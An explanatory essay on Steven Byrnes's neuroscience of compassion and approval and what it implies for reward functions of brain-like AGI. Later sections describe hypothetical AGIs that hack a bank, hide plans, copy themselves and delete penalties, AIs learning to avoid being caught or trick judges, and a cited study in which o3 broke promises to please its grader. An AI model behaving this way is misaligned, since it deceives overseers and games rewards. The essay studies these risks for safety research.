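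One reader doubted that "she's happy" has much in common with actually being happy. Byrnes answered that the two only need to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. Without some overlap, people couldn't apply the same word to both or carry what they know about one over to the other. That seems right, though it doesn't show that the overlap is strong enough to drive the concept finder. Byrnes thinks these shifts of attention are too brief for people to notice, so they can't check this by introspection either.

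### Why the learning has to stop

If the concept finder kept learning while Anna watched Ben, she would soon stop reacting to other people's injuries. Suppose it predicts a displeasure of 8 whenever the pain concept is active. Anna's own hand is fine, so the correct value for her is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction would fall to 4 after the first accident and to 2 after the second.

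Byrnes's solution is to set the learning rate to zero unless Anna is attending to her own body. The predictor still produces an output while she looks at Ben, but his accident can't retrain it. The next time she burns herself, learning resumes and confirms the old link. Byrnes isn't sure how the brain would do this. The Steering Subsystem might silence the error signal, or a chemical such as acetylcholine might control the learning rate separately.

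The next evening, Anna is at home thinking about Ben's hand. No detector fires, since there is nobody to see or hear. But the social attention reflex also has a learned predictor, which the detectors trained in earlier meetings to respond to thoughts of Ben. The predictor can now trigger the reflex without the detectors. The remaining steps then run as before, and Anna finds the memory unpleasant.

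In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a spider to explain why the reward circuit itself has to generalise in this way. Disliking a large spider nearby is adaptive even when it is out of sight, but the genome can only build a detector for a spider in view. If the innate reaction stopped whenever the spider was out of sight, the brain would soon learn to treat unseen spiders as harmless, and people could cure their fear by closing their eyes. Predictors that feed into the reward circuit prevent this by making the thought of the spider produce real negative reward. The same mechanism can keep a person caring about a friend's suffering after the friend has left the room.

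### From perceived pain to compassion or spite

A signal that someone is in pain doesn't yet make Anna want to do anything about it. For that, Byrnes proposes a "compassion/spite circuit", which combines the signal with two others. One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. The other is a brief jump in arousal, which marks how much is at stake in dealing with this person. A rough formula for the effect is

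$$V \propto A \times F \times P,$$

where $P$ is the pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), $F$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, $A$ is the jump in arousal and $V$ is the resulting valence. Ben's pain makes $P$ negative, so if he is a friend the thought of it is unpleasant and the thought of relieving it is attractive. If Ben is a hated rival, the sign flips and Anna enjoys the sight. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but the boss's moods matter more because $A$ is larger.

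The real relationship would be messier than a product. Byrnes suspects that very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, and that switching from friend to enemy changes what people do as well as how much they care. He also doesn't specify most of what determines the friend setting. If someone is often around when good things happen, for example because they bring food, the setting for that person probably moves towards "friend", but he expects many other innate circuits to affect it.

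### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In 2025 Byrnes sorted the circuit's output into four kinds, by whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
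| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward explains why Anna drives Ben to the hospital, but also why people look away from suffering. If a friend's misery is unpleasant to think about, Anna can get relief by helping him, thinking about something else or deciding that he is really fine. Byrnes points to compassion fatigue, in which people who work with the traumatised burn out and quit. He is puzzled that people ever keep looking. He thinks other forces hold their attention, including anxiety, love and the pleasure of being someone whom others would find compassionate, so on his account Sympathy Reward can't produce ordinary decency by itself.

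Approval Reward does not need a second circuit. When Ben turns to Anna and says hello, his voice and gaze trigger her social attention reflex, and at that moment he is almost certainly thinking about her. The feelings she picks up from him are therefore mostly about her, and over the years she learns to want people to be pleased with her in particular. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds but ignore those of 40-year-olds, or make a show of breaking them. The older teenagers seem impressive and important, so their approval matters more. Byrnes once thought that how much someone's approval matters depends on how much you admire them, but he now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel, which would explain why a compliment from a boss you only mildly like can still make your week.

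The circuit would respond to an insult because the person seems displeased while attending to you, so insults would not need their own detector. This explanation works well for angry insults but less well for amused ones. A friend who laughs at you is enjoying himself while thinking about you, which should feel good under the simple formula. The circuit therefore needs some addition to cover mockery. Perhaps the laughter first moves him towards "enemy", or perhaps you perceive contempt as a kind of displeasure.

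Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the craving for approval vary fairly independently, though we might expect them to go together if one circuit produces both rewards. He suggests that the balance depends on which cues set the circuit off. Someone who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. This could be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since some pattern of cues could explain almost any mixture of compassion and approval-seeking. It does suggest that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal should lean towards seeking status, but Byrnes calls this prediction weak and hasn't checked it.

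A reader also asked why Approval Reward, which explains why people follow norms, would make them punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that you value honesty. Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed two stages. First, people get angry at whoever is making their lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza and the other's vote for sushi means she doesn't get it. Second, everyone learns that anger shows what a person cares about, so anger at a liar can then impress a friend who values honesty. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out how the first quarrel shifts one sister's view of the other towards "enemy".

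### Which parts have evidence behind them

The detectors are the best-supported part of this account. Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else when mating, fighting and parenting, so something innate must pick those members out. Newborn monkeys' preference for face-like images also fits this. Byrnes is less sure where the detectors are. He favours the superior colliculus for vision but says detection might happen partly or entirely in a neighbouring nucleus, and he distrusts the methods of some papers on the subject.

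Byrnes cites two rat studies on compassion. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats choosing between the arms of a T-shaped maze used the choice to help other rats. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats released only those restrained rats towards which they were friendly. A friend setting should produce this kind of help, which is flexible and depends on the relationship. But Byrnes says neither result requires his circuit, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, so the spite half of the circuit has no clear counterpart in rodents.

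Byrnes's account requires an arousal signal that can rise and fall within a single glance. Clayton and colleagues (2004) recorded changes that fast, within half a second, in the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem nucleus that Byrnes thinks controls arousal.

Most of the rest is hypothesis. Nobody has identified the cells that produce the social attention reflex, but Byrnes would look first in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He guesses that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the hypothalamic cells for hunger and fullness do, but as far as he knows, researchers haven't found them. The concept finder might be in the medial prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex, the insula or somewhere else.

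In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the detectors and the basic predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism, and describes the social circuits as oversimplified at best. The experiments he cites mainly concern the detection of other animals and the helping that may follow. The step that would solve the symbol grounding problem is reading another person's feelings through concepts learned from one's own body. This step comes between detection and helping, and it has not been tested directly.

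### Why there could be no innate drive for status

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes doubts that a pursuit of status that people hide from themselves explains as much human behaviour as some writers, including Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, think. When a reader asked why, he replied that status is too abstract to be an innate goal. He granted that people obviously come to want it, so the brain solves the symbol grounding problem somehow, but he argued that no realistic genetic mechanism could single out status specifically.

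The circuit Byrnes proposes responds to how people seem to feel while they attend to you. It cannot distinguish a rise in your social rank from a neighbour's delight that you fixed her bicycle. Seeking credit, following norms and wanting status would all grow from the same reward, and none would be a secret means to another.

Byrnes rejects the hidden-motive part for a similar reason. He thinks genes can't make people ignorant of one particular motive, just as no edit to an image classifier's training code could leave it confused only about the tyres of one particular car model.

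This argument depends on the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes concedes in *Social drives 2* that putting prestige at the centre is a minor error, since both theories predict more or less the same actions. The theories differ on pride. People sometimes stand by a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them for it, and some care how a cartoon character would judge them. A learned habit of imagining an admirer's reaction could explain both cases, whereas a drive for actual status would not easily explain the cartoon case.

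### Can the genome reach learned concepts at all?

Alex Turner's objection applies the same reasoning more widely. Turner and Quintin Pope are the main developers of shard theory, which holds that human values form through learning, shaped by fairly simple innate rewards. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner imagines programmers who want an AI to care about trees. Before training, they can't write code that counts the trees in its model of the world, because they don't know where or how the network will represent a tree. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't specify where or how a brain will represent death, so it can't hardwire a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same applies to thoughts about family, sunk costs or a rival's higher status. The genome can connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, because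 it determines where the retinal cells are.

Turner thinks concepts don't form in places predictable enough for an innate circuit to locate them. The cortex of people born blind develops a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would miss the concept, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others that circuit was supposed to supply. By August 2022, Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 3%.

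Byrnes agrees with much of Turner's argument. Turner's essay builds on one of Byrnes's earlier posts about symbol grounding, and Turner thanks him for feedback. Both think the cortex probably starts out random and that there is no innate detector for status. Byrnes also no longer uses the fear of death as an example of an innate drive.

Turner and Byrnes disagree about how people come to care about others. Turner asks why almost everyone does if the genome can't build a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about other people, and he prefers explanations that don't need "a fancy workaround". Byrnes's paper describes such a workaround. In his scheme, the genome specifies what trains a predictor, which kind of input it gets and when it may learn. The predictor then finds the concept wherever it has formed in that particular brain, so the genome doesn't need to specify the concept's location.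 This can also work in blind people, because voices and touch can trigger the reflex too. Byrnes notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which he thinks suggests that these intuitions don't depend on innate responses to facial expressions.

A critic of Turner's essay had already argued that learned models stay bound to older circuits because they learn partly by predicting bodily signals. For example, thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off fear. Turner asked whether anyone knew this, and whether it gave the genome access to abstract concepts. On Byrnes's account, it gives access to a few. The body supplies correct answers for pain, pleasure and arousal, but not for "sunk cost" or "higher status than me". A predictor can therefore learn to find the first three, and innate circuits can then respond to them in thoughts about someone else. The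 argument still holds for most of the items on Turner's list. The main exception is concern for other people, which Turner found most puzzling.

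## The parallel with an AGI's reward function

If human motives begin with a reward function, an AGI that learns as the brain does, which Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, would need one too. Its trained model corresponds to the Learning Subsystem and its reward code to the Steering Subsystem. Programmers would write the reward code, whereas evolution produced the brain's Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the programmers' choice of reward function is by far the best opportunity to influence the motives the AGI develops.

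Evolution tried out countless reward functions over whole lifetimes, but programmers can't do the same because a large training run is too expensive to repeat millions of times. They therefore write the reward code by hand and use automated search to adjust a few numbers at most. Some people hope that groups of kind AGIs would outcompete groups of selfish ones, as may have happened among early humans. Byrnes replies that competition can't favour kind AGIs unless somebody first builds one, and that nobody knows what code would produce one.

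### Which drives would developers include?

Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Does he expect it in an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that intelligence requires | Perhaps curiosity, and attention to people and speech | Yes, because the AGI wouldn't work otherwise |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, sense of fairness, disgust, awe, hunger | Only if researchers work out the circuits and persuade developers to use them |
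| New drives | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, because they are the obvious way to get useful work |

An AGI would need a curiosity drive mainly at the start, when it knows too little to tell which information is useful. Later, an AGI that wants to design a solar cell will look for information because that helps with the design, so developers could probably switch the curiosity drive off. A drive to pay attention to speech needs only a program that recognises human speech, which is easy to build today. Byrnes therefore thinks a competent researcher might get the essential drives right within a couple of tries. An AGI can make money without compassion, which is much harder to build because nobody has confirmed how the brain produces it.

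Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require human social instincts is high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them very well. They understood language, mathematics and themselves, and they carried out elaborate plans, so we would call a machine with the same abilities an AGI. Such people can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without caring about either. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes classes that tried to teach psychopaths empathy and only made them better at faking it.

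As further evidence, Byrnes cites autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. These cases don't show that a mind could develop with no social drives at all, and Byrnes grants that even sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He accounts for this by listing attention to people among the drives that intelligence may require. His argument requires only that compassion be optional, and sociopaths are good evidence that it is.

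### The bank-balance AI

Suppose a company rewards an AGI for every rise in a bank balance:

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t-1},$$

where $B_t$ is the balance at time $t$ and $r_t$ the reward. At first the AGI knows few ways to raise the balance, and the programmers can block any they dislike. It learns to do profitable work, and the company is pleased. Byrnes thinks this would really succeed for a while.

Then the AGI becomes capable enough to find other methods. If a day's trading earns $1,000 and a loan brings in $1 million, the loan gets a thousand times the reward because the formula leaves out the debt, even though the company is no richer. The programmers could subtract debts, but an AGI that can hack the bank's website can change the balance instead. It may fully understand that nobody wanted this, but the formula gives it no reason to care.

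Small versions of this failure are common. A graduate student once used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The program won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. This was harmless because the program had no model of the wider world and the student could fix the rules afterwards. A capable AGI could foresee such a fix. Being switched off would stop the deposits, so the AGI would have a reason to hide its plans, copy itself and gather resources. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to do these things.

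Adding a penalty for hacking might not help. Like the person who has never tried cocaine, the AGI would judge a plan by the values it has already learned, and it would have learned nothing from a penalty that has never fired. If it understood its own code, it could also delete the penalty before hacking.

Byrnes agrees with critics that RL agents don't literally maximise their reward functions, but says an AGI that wanted a mix of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, since neither would care whether people lived. That seems right for any AGI that pursues long-term goals in the real world. He expects developers to keep working until they build one, because they want machines that can carry out ambitious plans.

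### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The bank-balance reward depends only on what the AGI does and what happens in the world. Byrnes calls this kind of reward function "behaviourist", and he thinks it leads to ruthlessness even when the programmers are trying to reward good conduct. If they punish an AGI whenever they catch it lying, the lies they miss go unpunished, so the AGI has more reason to learn "don't get caught" than "don't lie". Similarly, an AGI rewarded when its supervisor smiles will probably come to want smiles rather than to be nice, because smiles are an easier concept to learn, come immediately before the reward, and match it more closely.

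Using a trained AI model as the judge has the same weakness. When researchers search for the image that maximises an image classifier's output, they get bizarre pictures that barely resemble the real object. Byrnes expects that someone paid for years to get high scores from a language-model judge would become an expert at tricking it.

Human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. Anna's memory of Ben's injured hand is unpleasant even when she is at home and doing nothing anyone could see. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feels ashamed. That thought is unpleasant, so it can count against the plan before he acts.

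This difference could explain why people, whom Byrnes also regards as RL agents, aren't ruthless all the time. But thought-dependent rewards aren't safe in general, because they also include the pleasure of imagining an enemy's suffering.

### Would a cortex alone be safe?

Jeff Hawkins's writings helped lead Byrnes to his two-part model of the brain, but Hawkins thinks AGI poses little risk of catastrophe. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex has no goals of its own and that the dangerous drives come from the old brain, so a machine modelled on the neocortex would not want to dominate anyone.

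Byrnes accepts much of this but says nobody plans to build a cortex by itself, and that it would have no motivation to do useful work. Developers will attach some kind of Steering Subsystem, so what matters is whether the combination is safe. Hawkins pays little attention to how they should design that subsystem.

Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins hopes that people will use their neocortex to overcome the "old brain" and build a better future. But if the neocortex has no goals, the desire for a better future can't come from it either. On Byrnes's account, leaving out the old brain would remove the good motives along with the bad ones.

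### Giving an AGI human-like social drives

Byrnes plans to give an AGI some of the good human motives. In his July 2026 notes, he imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex learns and asks him what reward function to write. He would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the drives that he thinks make people want their friends to be happy and want their friends to think well of them. He would leave out spite, perhaps by fixing the "friend or enemy" setting at "friend".

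Sympathy alone would be disastrous, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and attach a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. This pride needn't depend on actual praise. For example, people who want to live up to a cartoon character don't try to brainwash the character into approving of them.

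He worries about three problems in particular:

- The AGI might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Its good conduct might depend on a slight chance of being caught, which would disappear once it was far more powerful than anyone else.
- It might follow social norms while gradually shifting them until they permitted the heroin drips.

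Byrnes argues both sides of the last two. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet annoying people hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that he mostly cares about being honest and correct, so he thinks honesty could survive a great imbalance of power, though only with the right setup. This evidence is thin, since he has never been powerful enough to lie without risk. He also thinks an AGI with foresight could notice shifting norms and object to them. Finally, he argues that overwhelming sympathy would lead to the drips and negligible sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know the right setting.

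Byrnes sees two ways to make an AGI take pride in honesty, and illustrates them with a proud wine connoisseur. The connoisseur might have taken up wine because his friends and heroes admire connoisseurs, or he might have loved the taste, come to admire people who share his enthusiasm, and so become proud of being like them. An AGI that followed the first route would probably learn to seem honest, because seeming honest wins approval. Byrnes therefore prefers the second, in which the AGI would innately dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, and would come to take pride in sharing what it had worked out. He is still unsure how this would happen, and calls part of the process an "internal cross-talk thing".

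Byrnes would use this AGI to study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and to tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He prefers it to an obliging assistant, which might flatter people to win their approval now or brainwash them to win it later. But he says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, and that his other ideas seem worse. Even if the AGI were right, people might not believe it. In early 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked him for his probability of an AI catastrophe, and he reluctantly said ninety percent.

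Several technical steps are also missing. The reward code would need to recognise the AGI's concepts of human emotions, and Byrnes has no complete model of those emotions to work from. Designers would also have to decide when the AGI's emotional reactions should keep learning. If the reactions always update on outside feedback, the AGI may learn to care only about what triggers the feedback, such as getting caught. If the reactions stop learning, they may not fit new situations. The solution proposed for the brain, in which Anna's predictor learns only while she attends to her own body, may not work for a machine without a body. Designers face a similar dilemma over values. Fixing today's values would prevent moral progress and might leave the AGI brittle in a changed world, but letting them change makes its future conduct unpredictable.

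### Must safe motives be human-like?

Byrnes says it would be surprising if copying biology were the best plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe motivations need not be human-like, and that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, developers wouldn't need to reconstruct compassion, but they would still need a way to make the AI behave reliably. Byrnes would object that behaviourist rewards can't do this in a brain-like AGI.

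William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed one such motive, a strong aversion to risk. An AI with this motive would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing control. In reply to a commenter who favoured the idea, Byrnes argued that payment matters only while people control what the AI can get. An AI free to act on its own could take what it wanted without risk. If people kept it confined and judged its plans, it might gain more by offering plans that sounded good than by offering plans that worked. The commenter answered that a risk-averse AI would value a guaranteed payment however rich it became, but conceded that Byrnes had found a real flaw.

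In October 2026 the neuroscientists Adam Marblestone and Anthony Zador took a position closer to Byrnes's, also looking to the brain's steering circuits for help with AI safety. Chen and Macosko found that the regions containing these circuits have a great variety of cell types, which suggests there would be a lot to reconstruct, though an AGI might need only a few of the circuits.

### How far does this apply to language models?

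Large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT fit the parallel only partly. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and the model's prediction becomes its output. Byrnes calls this true imitation and says that no animal learns this way. A child, for example, can't tell from hearing someone speak how to move its own larynx.

RL comes after imitative learning in LLM training. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a July 2026 post, Byrnes says a model gets far less information from an hour of computing when it is used for RL than when it is used for imitation. He guesses that RL uses about 20% of training compute. He contrasts LLMs with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in 72 hours of training. In his view, LLMs take in human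 knowledge by imitation, and RL then adjusts how they use it.

Small adjustments can still have large effects. Byrnes imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, where a model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}.$$

If RL raises the chance of getting each step right to 95%, the chance of getting all 20 right becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Byrnes says the model hasn't discovered a new path to the solution, since it could already take every step. But people using the model can now get it to solve a problem that it had almost no chance of solving before.

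*My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026) describes the cortex's learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs", exactly as Byrnes's review had the previous year. Between the two reviews, LLMs worked on software for hours at a time and produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes told Shapira that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. He said in July that experts could quickly understand such mathematical results using concepts they already had, whereas a teenager needs years of study to understand advanced number theory.

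AI systems settled much more famous problems that autumn, so "more powerful" is hard to defend as a general ranking, but Byrnes's claim is narrower. He imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, and doubts that they would build science and technology from nothing, as humanity did. They could hold new ideas in their working text, but he thinks they would need to keep changing their weights to build on those ideas indefinitely. Solving a hard problem with existing knowledge doesn't test that ability. He expects that LLMs that could keep learning by changing their weights would also become less friendly, because most of their abilities would no longer come from imitation.

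A reader of the July post questioned whether the amount of information matters much for safety, since imitation might supply nearly all of a model's facts while RL shapes its goals. Byrnes largely agreed. He said he couldn't work out from first principles how quickly RL would wear away a model's niceness, but that there was now some evidence.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tested whether models do what their developers want or what they believe will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores them. The two usually coincide, so to separate them the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave each copy different beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership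 prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers didn't state this in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They repeated this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from an RL run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
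|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding evaluations about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, models also sided increasingly with the grader over users or developers as RL continued, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that later models were simply more influenced by any document they read. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

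The 87% figure needs careful interpretation because the late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. It could be honest, but whether it was honest depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The models were also unfinished, so the figures don't show how a released model would behave.

The results fit Byrnes's view of what RL does to motives, and they support the reader's point that a small share of training can have a large effect. They don't show that reward is the models' ultimate goal, because a model that satisfied the grader only to protect some other goal would get the same score.
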